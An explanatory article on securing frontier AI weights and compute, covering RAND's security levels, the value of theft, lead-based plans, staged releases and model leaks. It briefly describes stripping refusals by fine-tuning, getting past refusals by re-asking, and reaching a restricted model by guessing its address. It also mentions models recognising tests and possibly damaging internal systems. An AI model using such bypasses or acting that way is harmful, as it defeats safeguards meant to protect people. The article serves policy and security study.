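# Securing advanced AI models and computing power as a precondition for AI transition plans

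## What is being protected, and which plans depend on it

Securing advanced AI means controlling who can obtain the most capable models and who can use the computing power that builds and runs them. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many plans for avoiding a catastrophe as very capable AI arrives. Most of these plans assume that the strongest models stay where their developers put them and that only authorized people use large amounts of computing power. Either assumption can be wrong, and why that matters depends on what a model physically is.

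### Weights, training and compute

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. When a user types a question, a computer multiplies and adds using these numbers to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, then repeats this for each following token. Engineers call this inference, or running a model.

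Training sets the values of the model's weights, which start out close to random. A computer works through trillions of tokens of text, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the correct token more likely. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, write software or refuse certain requests. "Compute" means both the chips and data centres that do this arithmetic and the amount of arithmetic they do.

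After training, everything an AI model has learned is stored in its weights, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of the weights at terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. That much data fits on a few consumer hard drives. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice a theft, and nobody can recall the copy. Most of the owner's safeguards, such as usage monitoring and account bans, work only on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

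RAND prioritizes guarding the weights over a model's other ingredients partly for practical reasons. The architecture is harder to protect because many staff need to know it and an engineer can remember it, and much of the training data comes from public websites. The weights are easier to protect because they are bulky and hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read the whole file, so a company can put them behind an interface that allows little more than sending questions and receiving answers.

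### Stealing compared with building

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights, is a useful example because its developer published the figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip busy. Running a model of this size takes far less computing power. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a deployment on 16 chips that answers 64 requests at a time. The two chips are of different types, so the 128-to-1 ratio is only a rough comparison, but someone who stole a model like this would also avoid the 57 days of training.

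A thief would also avoid paying for the work that came before the final training run. DeepSeek put the cost of its final run at about $5.6 million. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, similarly estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research.

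Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that research staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and hardware for most of the rest. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, roughly estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing the weights of a 2024 model would save the thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

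These sums have grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives training costs of $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, though RAND cites a figure nearly twice as high for GPT-4. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a final training run has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Presumably a good part of this spending pays for serving customers. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front.

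A single copy, by contrast, runs on hardware that a small firm can rent. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, published by the Belgian research institute imec in July 2026, tested several models on the same 64 programming tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, solved 63.3 per cent of them on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells as a service, solved 62.5 per cent. The GLM run took 101 minutes and cost about $71 at rental prices, or $1.11 a task. Running a stolen model of similar size would cost about the same.

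In the same test, the server was already three times slower than the commercial service when eight people used it at once. So one copy is cheap to run, but a large workforce of copies is not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. A criminal gang could run a stolen model on one rented server, but a state that wanted millions of copies doing research would need enormous data centres of its own. Plans for AI therefore have to account for compute as well as weights, and a country can keep control of one while losing the other.

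Sources disagree somewhat about how much the bare file is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold that it gives a thief a usable capability immediately, with no further research. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, thought a thief would probably also have to rebuild much of the surrounding software and working practice to get the full benefit. The imec result is some evidence against Karnofsky's view. The engineers ran GLM-5.2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and it still kept pace with Anthropic's model, so a thief could probably use off-the-shelf software, at least for programming. A leading company's private research tools may be harder to replace.

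Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training or running models cheaper or better, are also worth stealing. They are useless to someone without compute, data and engineers, but a well-equipped rival could apply a stolen method to every model it trains afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some secrets more valuable than any single model. Rivals can also gain some of a model's abilities without accessing its weights by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

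### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against one of those classes. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

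| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Duration | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
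| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | About 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades and skills years ahead of public knowledge |

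RAND puts insiders (people with legitimate access who steal, leak or give in to coercion) at SL3 with crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money, but RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The defences overlap only in part, and an SL3 system needs both sets.

Each budget covers one specific operation. RAND cautions against judging a system safe because breaking in from scratch would be expensive, since a state agency has already paid for its tools and can reuse them at little cost. Agencies can also try repeatedly. The most capable states can mount more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

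Repetition matters because even a good defence works only most of the time. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, makes the levels more exact: a system reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt, by the matching class of attacker, to take the weights in under two months. On that definition, and supposing that each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding, since 0.95 to the power of 14 is about 0.49. (Dean put leading American AI startups at SL2 at the end of 2024.)

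RAND words its definitions more cautiously towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim that a data centre meets SL5 is therefore an informed judgement that other experts may well reject.

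### Five kinds of plan

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, borrows the military term "theory of victory" for a plan that names both a safe end state and a way to reach it. The group says theft matters so much to such plans partly because people can copy a model and pass it on once it exists, even though building the first very capable one may take a rich company or state, as building a nuclear weapon does. Five approaches come up repeatedly, often combined in one proposal.

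A careful developer or country might try to keep a lead over its rivals, measured by how long they would need to match its current capability, and use that time to make AI safe. Karnofsky thought that a lead of several months could allow huge amounts of safety research, with early AI systems doing much of the work. The plan assumes that rivals cannot copy the weights and catch up overnight, and that the leader has enough compute to run those systems.

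Staged deployment means releasing a model first inside the company, then to vetted users, then to the public, with checks between the steps. It assumes the weights are not leaked or stolen before the checks are done. It also assumes the model runs only on compute the developer can monitor, because otherwise the later stages would not restrict anyone.

Under a pause, developers stop training models beyond some level of capability, for a fixed time or indefinitely. Convergence Analysis judges that an indefinite worldwide pause would require unprecedented coordination and tight control over access to compute. Supporters of such a pause have to assume that nobody can secretly gather enough chips to train beyond the limit, and that existing dangerous models stay secure.

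Treaties add inspection and agreed limits between states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, proposes institutions named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaties rely on inspectors being able to find and account for large amounts of compute, and on any party that breaks the agreement needing a long time to reach a forbidden capability. A stolen set of weights could cut that breakout time to days.

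Finally, states might deter one another by threatening to sabotage or punish any project that seems about to give its owner overwhelming power. The threat works only if the project depends on data centres that a rival can identify and disable. If there are copies of the weights on chips elsewhere, destroying the known site may achieve little.

### What it means to call security a precondition

Security is a precondition of a plan if the plan can no longer work as intended once security fails. Things may still turn out well by luck. Karnofsky, for instance, saw a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little extra effort, so a theft that wrecked a plan to hold a lead would not necessarily cause disaster. But it would remove the reason for expecting the plan to help.

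Let *S* be the event that weights and compute stay under control for as long as a plan requires, and *W* the event that the plan succeeds. Security is strictly necessary if P(*W* | not *S*) = 0, and sufficient if P(*W* | *S*) = 1. Real plans lie between these extremes, and the difference P(*W* | *S*) − P(*W* | not *S*) measures how much a plan depends on security. Suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of success with good security and 15 per cent without it. The plan depends heavily on security, but even with good security it fails four times in ten, perhaps because the model pursues goals that its makers never intended.

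Karnofsky drew the same distinction in his 2023 playbook. He listed four main interventions: alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For each of the first three, he described a success so large that it could put the world in a very good position even if everything else went poorly. The only such case he could think of for information security, which he called "somewhat far-fetched", was a computing environment secure enough to contain a misaligned AI more capable than people.

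Karnofsky also answered the objection that protection against theft is hopeless. Imperfect measures could still force a thief to spend months on each attempt, and in some plans a delay of months is what the defender needs. Plans differ a good deal in how much protection they need. A company that wants to hold a lead over a rival state has to keep out SL5-class operations, but perhaps only until its safety research has produced results. An indefinite pause needs protection for as long as it lasts, and in its early years protecting chips may matter more than protecting weights, since the models it is meant to prevent do not yet exist. Convergence Analysis also discusses a plan outside the five, defensive acceleration, in which developers advance protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones. This plan probably depends less on secrecy than the others, because it aims at a world that can withstand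 dangerous capabilities even when many actors have them, though an early theft would shorten the defenders' head start.

Convergence Analysis suggests favouring measures that support several plans at once when nobody knows which plan will prevail. Better security supports most of the plans above, but it can weaken deterrence, because a threat to sabotage a project is ineffective if no outsider can get into it. In Dean's scenario, fear of American cyberattacks is a main reason China locks down its national AI project.

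## Plans that rely on holding a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down to study its models and fix the problems it finds, and still finish first if the delay is shorter than its lead. If it stops improving its models altogether, a rival six months behind will catch up in six months. Anything that shortens the lead therefore leaves less time for safety work.

### Spending a lead

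A leader can also slow down without stopping. Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, one of them six months ahead, and the leader moves half its staff and chips to safety. Each month it now makes half a month's progress while the rival makes a full month's, so the rival catches up after a year. By then the leader has done as much safety work as if it had stopped for six months and moved everything to safety. The extra calendar time still helps with work that can't be hurried, such as negotiating with a foreign government. In practice a leader would get less time than this, because it doesn't know its lead exactly. If its lead could be anywhere between four and eight months, a cautious company will plan for four.

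Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they need, and so by how much time they give safety researchers. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives them about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work before handing further research over to AI. Under Plan D, there is almost no lead, and a small team inside a mostly unwilling company does what it can with limited compute. Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated safety effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and the plans differ in more than time, since a government willing to secure a three-year lead would probably also use it better.

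The longest plans are also hard to bring about. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than people at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary by the Japanese firm Timewell, the AI Futures Project gives this plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and considers a race at full speed the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 per cent.

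A company with a lead of only months also has to choose when to use that time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues for saving most of it until AI is nearly ready to take over the research, even though this raises the risk of losing control before then. If that is right, the company has to keep its lead until that point, when its model weights are most worth stealing.

### What a theft leaves

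Take a leader six months ahead of a rival state that progresses at the same pace. The rival copies a model that the leader finished two months ago and needs one month to get it running on its own chips. The leader moves on during that month, so when the copy starts working, the thief is where the leader was three months earlier. The lead has fallen from six months to three. In general, if *L* is the old lead, *a* the age of the stolen model and *d* the delay in getting it running, then

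lead after the theft = the smaller of *L* and *a* + *d*.

Theft would cut even a two-year lead to three months, so the plans with the most time would lose the most. Greenblatt's Plan B would become a short version of Plan C. Under Plan C, a company nine months ahead would lose two thirds of its lead, while a company two months ahead would lose nothing, because its rival's own model is already better than the stolen one. Plan D has hardly any lead to lose, though the small safety team could lose what influence it has if new competitors appeared. Plan A's ten years come from an agreement. A thief outside the agreement could keep developing the stolen model as fast as its chips allowed, so the plan depends as much on controlling compute as on controlling weights.

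Whether a lead grows back after a theft depends on how fast each side moves afterward. The table starts from the three-month gap in the example and shows the gap six months later, measured in months of the leader's full-speed work. Each side's pace is assumed to be proportional to its chips, the efficiency of the methods it uses on them, and the share of its effort that goes into capability.

| Thief's chips, compared with the leader's | Efficiency of the thief's methods | Leader's effort spent on safety | Gap after six months |
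|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | None | 3 months |
| Half | Equal | None | 6 months |
| Half | Half | None | 7.5 months |
| Half | Equal | Half | 3 months |
| Equal | Equal | Half | None |

A leader with twice the thief's chips can put half its effort into safety indefinitely without its lead shrinking, whereas a leader with no such advantage has six months before the thief catches up. Algorithmic secrets matter because they determine how much the thief gets out of each chip. This comparison is simplified, since doubling the chips rarely doubles the pace of research, and a stolen model that can do research will itself speed up the thief.

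### The American lead in 2026

Estimates of the American lead over China vary from almost nothing to about nine months. Epoch AI has the longest record, an index that combines many tests. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

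Small percentage gaps between US and Chinese AI models can hide a large difference, because strong and weaker models score close together on easy tests. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both solved 96 per cent of one set of competition maths problems, but on an unpublished software-engineering test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent.

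CAISI combines such results by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

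The choice of tests matters just as much. DeepSeek's own selection implied a gap of about two months, while CAISI's implied eight. CAISI's figure is more believable because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. But a rival can match the leader in one field and still be well behind overall. GLM-5.2, for example, kept up with Claude Opus 4.8 on imec's programming tasks.

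In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that even when models' scores are agreed, there is more than one way to convert them into a gap in months. If a Chinese model released in July scores between a weaker American model from January and a stronger one from May, the gap is six months counting from the weaker model and two counting from the stronger. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines.

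None of these methods covers models that companies keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good private models, and American companies hold some back too. A plan to hold a lead depends on the gap between these private models, which outsiders can't measure. For public models, the best-supported estimate of the gap is six to eight months, but reports disagree about where it is heading. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

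All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A leader that wants to slow down needs to know how long the rival would take to close the gap, which is longer if the rival moves more slowly on its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If China could manage only half its present pace without that help, an eight-month gap would take 16 months to close, so security could lengthen a lead as well as preserve it.

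Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly forecasts that the US could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures. The forecast also depends on Chinese companies not finding a way around the chip shortage.

### The theft of Agent-2

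*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) presents a scenario that includes a theft of this kind. In mid-2026, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. Its leaders believe they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, and they debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. They decide to wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

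The US notices the theft and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. By August the theft has closed most of the lead, but DeepCent is still two months behind, and a shortage of chips stops China from catching up. DeepCent's AI systems make its algorithmic research ten times faster, while OpenBrain's make its research 25 times faster. OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10 per cent, and AI 2027 expects the gap to widen.

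A two-month lead also represents more research by then than it would have in 2025. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from ten in June to 25 in August, so two months of its work equals between 20 and 50 months of algorithmic research at the old human pace. If AI can do safety research equally fast, even a short lead could allow a great deal of it. But each month of lead would also matter more militarily, and officials would be less willing to give any up.

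Dean, who wrote the scenario's security forecast, assumed that companies would not reach SL3 until 2026 and that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with the weights at the end of 2024. Secrets would be even harder to guard than weights. Stealing the weights requires getting a few terabytes out of a data centre, but a kilobyte a month could carry the most useful ideas, and an employee can remember that much. Dean assumed that about one in 200 of the employees with access to such secrets was already passing them to China, rising to one in 100 in 2026. The starting figure roughly matches the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project.

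Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and many respondents found it plausible that even 200 closely watched employees would include a spy or someone being coerced. People who attend these workshops probably worry about theft more than most security professionals, so the polls are weak evidence about when a theft will happen. They do suggest that specialists did not find the story far-fetched.

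As of December 2026, the six-month gap in *AI 2027* looks about right, but its account of how China keeps up looks less accurate. In the scenario, China depends on secrets, smuggled chips and one major theft, whereas tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, which the scenario leaves out. The projected arrival of superintelligence has also moved later, from the end of 2027 in *AI 2027* to 2030, if governments do nothing, in the AI Futures Project's later scenario. tilmanr and Schaeffer note that some forecasts have since moved earlier again.

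### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for strict security at AI companies in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He most feared a theft just as models became able to do AI research by themselves. Each improvement could then speed up the next, in what he and others call an intelligence explosion, and a thief could start its own explosion no matter how far behind it had been. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the US might still come out ahead after such a theft. But he thought it would have a reasonable margin for safety with a lead of one to two years and none with a lead of one to two months.

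He considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting model weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good, but that companies were already inventing the methods for much stronger systems. He estimated that better algorithms made each chip about three times as effective every year, so two years of unpublished methods would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in chips. He guessed that export controls raised China's compute costs perhaps threefold. He also thought companies could keep such secrets, since only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

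Security slows research, and a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown may lose customers to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner concluded that companies would do too little without government help. He thought the choice was easy for the country as a whole, because it is better to keep a lead that grows at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose it all to theft at once. Calculating the effect on the lead also favours security, though less dramatically. Against a rival that had been moving at the same pace, a 10 per cent slowdown shortens the lead by a tenth of a month every month. At that rate, it would take 30 months to lose the three months lost to theft in the earlier example. The strictest measures he wanted, such as having all researchers work in sealed government-style facilities, would presumably slow research by more than 10 per cent.

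Events since 2024 have not settled whether he was right about secrets. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, and warned that they would leak the key ones within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models are now months behind. Leaks could explain that, but Chinese researchers may instead have worked out similar methods on their own. In that case, secrecy would preserve the lead for less time than he hoped.

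### Whether security makes racing worse

Aschenbrenner took it for granted that protecting a lead makes the world safer. Some people who share his concern about AI risk are less sure, because secure weights make winning the race worth more. If the loser can steal the winner's model within months, the winner's advantage is brief. Good security makes it last longer, so each side has more reason to hurry. Companies might also invest less in a model if they expect competitors to have it soon.

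Secrecy can also add to the fear of a rival's lead. Suppose two states are equally advanced, but each sees a one-in-four chance that the other is far ahead. Each speeds up to be safe, notices the other doing the same, and speeds up again. A state that could steal its rival's model would at least know how its own compared.

This argument is borrowed from nuclear arms control, where counting the other side's missiles can calm both sides. But stealing a model, unlike counting missiles, gives a state the capability itself. The state can also use the model to develop the next one, whereas owning missiles does little to help a country build more. Suppose the leader expects to reach superintelligence in nine months at full speed. A rival with the same model and a quarter of the chips might need 36 months, but the leader can't rule out that it will need only 12, so the leader can safely spare three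 months for safety work. If the rival first had to spend a year building the model itself, the leader could spare 15 months. States could also reassure each other through inspections or supervised access to each other's models, although a state would find it hard to prove that it was showing its strongest model.

Companies' behaviour so far gives little sign that the prospect of being copied holds back investment. Chinese developers have followed American ones within months since 2023, yet Anthropic's spending on compute has grown many times over. Anthropic expects a close race to make companies release models sooner, with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. The worry about racing is strongest between two states with similar compute, where a theft would make them equals. If the thief has far fewer chips, the winner pulls ahead again, so the prospect of theft does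 little to make winning less attractive.

Another objection is that weak security might slow AI development. A government that suddenly recognised the danger might order companies to stop until they had secured their data centres, and securing them earlier would remove the reason for that pause. Aschenbrenner described this situation as a danger to the US, which would have to choose between continuing and letting China take its models, or waiting and risking its lead.

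The pause happens, however, only if the government acts before the thief does. A company with poor security may well build a model that greatly speeds up research, simply because customers will pay for it. If a rival steals the model and the government then locks down the company, officials will see a competitor close behind and want to go faster. Events follow this order in *AI 2027*, where military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team after the theft of Agent-2, and the White House later draws up plans to give the company its American competitors' data centres. Even a pause that began before a theft might come too early to be of much use, because engineers would spend it rebuilding data centres. A company that had already rebuilt them could save its pause until its models could do most of the safety research.

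## Plans that release models in stages

A developer without a long lead can still reduce the danger from a new model by releasing it in stages. The early stages give the developer time to find problems and selected outsiders time to prepare before everyone can use the model. But anyone with a leaked copy of the weights can use the model without waiting for its general release.

### From internal use to general release

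OpenAI tried an early form of staged deployment in 2019. It published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi treats GPT-2 as the only precedent for Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public.

Anthropic first checked Mythos Preview before most of its own staff could use it. In the system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explains that it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, because it worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. According to *Section 4a* of hugobowne's summary of the card, Anthropic's teams ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel during the review but missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only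 when staff used the model under monitoring.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often recognise that they are in a test. This is an argument for releasing models in stages, since some problems appear only when people give a model real work. It also suggests that tests alone are a poor guide to when the next stage should begin.

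Anthropic next offered Mythos Preview to outside partners. The model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It had also written working attacks for many of these flaws without human help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, but the company expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted defenders to start repairs before then. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, offered access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

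Before a general release, Anthropic wanted filters that could block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to try them first on a weaker model. By November 2026 it considered them good enough. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can now buy Fable 5.2, which has filters for risky subjects, while vetted security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

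### Safeguards outside and inside the weights

Many of a hosted model's safeguards are in the software around it. When a customer sends a request, the developer's servers check the account. A separate program, called a classifier, examines the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The servers also keep records, by default for 30 days with Mythos 5.2, which can help staff notice someone splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces. If staff find misuse, they can ban the account or switch the model off. Anthropic's customers temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and the company restored it to some American organisations after the government agreed.

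These controls don't apply to a stolen copy of a model. Anyone who stole the weights behind the public Fable 5.2 would presumably get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users of Mythos 5.2, so a developer still has to guard a model's weights after general release.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the weights on many examples of such requests paired with refusals. A thief gets this safeguard along with the file, but can remove it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes little training because the model keeps the ability to do what it was trained to refuse. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200.

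People can get past some models' safeguards without retraining the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they can get round GLM-5.2's limits.

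A developer can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A thief then has to teach the model the subject as well as train it not to refuse. This approach may work for a narrow subject such as growing a particular pathogen, but it is less promising for hacking, which uses much the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Why nobody can recall a leaked model

Two leaks from earlier staged releases show how quickly weights can spread. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It sent the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to one another. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits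 a second can download in a little over five hours.

Meta asked the websites GitHub and Hugging Face to take down copies and download tools. This made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but Meta could not shut down the torrent, which had no central server. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Days later, researchers at Stanford University trained that model to follow instructions, at a cost of less than $600, and hobbyists soon copied the method. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

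In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model from the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, which may have helped it find the source. Mensch commented on the download page, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral. Other users expanded the compressed file and blended it with other models.

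Both companies had given the weights themselves to outsiders during a restricted stage, so a single recipient could end the restriction by leaking them. Even near-perfect cooperation would not have undone the leak. Suppose 1,000 people have a file, and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Even if every copy were deleted, the owner couldn't confirm it, because nobody can count the copies on disconnected drives.

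Neither leak did obvious serious harm. The models were weak by today's standards, and people used LLaMA for much worthwhile research. The two cases are therefore good evidence of how fast a model can spread, but not of how much damage a dangerous one would do.

Unlike the person who posted LLaMA, a spy agency would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so the staged release would still delay access for criminals and other states. But the developer might never learn of the theft, and would then keep planning as though its partners had a head start over everyone, including the agency.

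### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's partners send requests to the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Unlike Meta's researchers, they never received the weights, and this limited the damage when unauthorized people gained access.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group located the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*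 (2026) reports that they guessed its web address from Anthropic's naming conventions, then used the model to build simple websites. The access is hardly in doubt, because Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The group was using a model on other people's servers, and there is no sign that anyone copied the weights, though some headlines called this a leak. Anthropic could close the route through the contractor and examine any records of what the group had asked. The users couldn't retrain the model and would lose it once the company ended their access. Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached its own systems, but VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it had ended their access.

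The episode still counts against relying on a list of approved users. The group used the model for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement that it was "investigating a report" suggests that its monitoring had not caught them. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that something like this was bound to happen. He also thought that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done so.

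Cutting off a user also doesn't undo what that user has already learned. A working attack on a web browser is a small file that the user can keep after losing access to the model that wrote it. Hostile users could have spent the same two weeks collecting such files.

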